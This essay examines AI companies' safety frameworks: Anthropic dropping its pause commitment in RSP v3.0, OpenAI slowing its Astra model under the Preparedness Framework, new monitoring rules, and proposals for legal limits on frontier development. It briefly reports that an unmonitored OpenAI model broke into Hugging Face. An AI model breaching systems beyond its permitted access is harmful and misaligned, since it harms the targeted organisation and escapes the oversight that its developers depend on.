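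Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. Anthropic explained that its capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and one security standard for the most dangerous models was more than any company could meet alone.

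The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds nonbinding public goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. It also drops the commitment to pause. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

Anthropic's reasons may be good, and it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels. But competition was predictable in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. One critic recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider all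 such promises by AI companies worthless. A broken promise can therefore damage other companies' credibility too.

OpenAI's trigger worked better at first. The *Preparedness Framework* dates from December 2023, long before any model could do what it describes. A model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

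On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. A promise written more than two and a half years earlier thus changed the company's actions before anyone was certain of the danger.

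Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks for models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. New monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20 percent. Staff are expected to stop an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false. This rule addresses the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic by deciding in advance what happens when nobody is sure.

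OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. A serious gap in the framework was that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face (a different model from Astra) because it had underestimated what that model could do. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release.

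So far OpenAI has added requirements, whereas Anthropic has dropped one, so the two revisions shouldn't count equally against the companies. But any change made just as a model reaches the point where a rule applies invites suspicion, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is fixing the rule or avoiding it. OpenAI could reduce the suspicion by publishing what the old rules would have required for Astra alongside what the new ones require.

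The deeper weakness is that a company's own leaders decide whether a model has reached a trigger and whether to change the rule. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, executives accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. SB 53 helps a little because a large developer that makes an important change to its published safety plan must explain why within 30 days, but the law does not prevent the change.

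### Shared limits on development

Companies say such promises are hard to keep alone. Suppose each of three companies would pause only if the others did, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of keeping its word. The chance that all three do is 51 percent. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. This is a smaller request than an immediate halt.

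Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think the US government could require companies to slow down now, but that preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. They propose starting with the simplest measure that fits the danger and moving towards better but harder ones:

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Only a stopgap |
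| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety work | Auditors need extensive access |
| Limit on the AI that does AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must recognise AI research |
| Maximum level of risk | Less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | Assessing risk is subjective |

The last option comes closest to the real aim, but the example shows how much depends on the number chosen. A risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent a year. A government that adopted that figure would accept a danger many people would consider intolerable, and critics would still complain after each quiet year that the rule had been needless.

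Anthropic's chief executive now also supports legal limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws on risk assessment, audits, outside evaluators inside companies, the speed at which AI improves itself, and the pace of development generally. He still considers a full pause unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. His company would gain if a law held its rivals to limits it had found too burdensome to accept alone, though that doesn't make the limits a bad idea.

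OpenAI has also proposed shared thresholds where developers would have to show that their safeguards work before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal leaves open the exact threshold and how a company would pass. Those details will be easier to settle before anyone has built a model near the threshold, because afterwards each company will know whether a given threshold would stop its rivals or itself.
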